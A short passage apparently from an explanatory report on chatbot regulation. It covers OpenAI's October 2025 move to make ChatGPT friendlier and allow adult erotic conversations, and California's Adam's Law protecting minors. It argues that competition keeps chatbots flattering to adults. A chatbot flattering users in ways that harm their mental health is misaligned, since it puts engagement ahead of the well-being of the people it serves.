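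OpenAI responded to that pressure in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. It also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these conversations might affect users' well-being.

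A law that binds every competitor reduces a company's risk of losing users by acting first. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. Most of the law's protections are for children, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering to adults still risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't.
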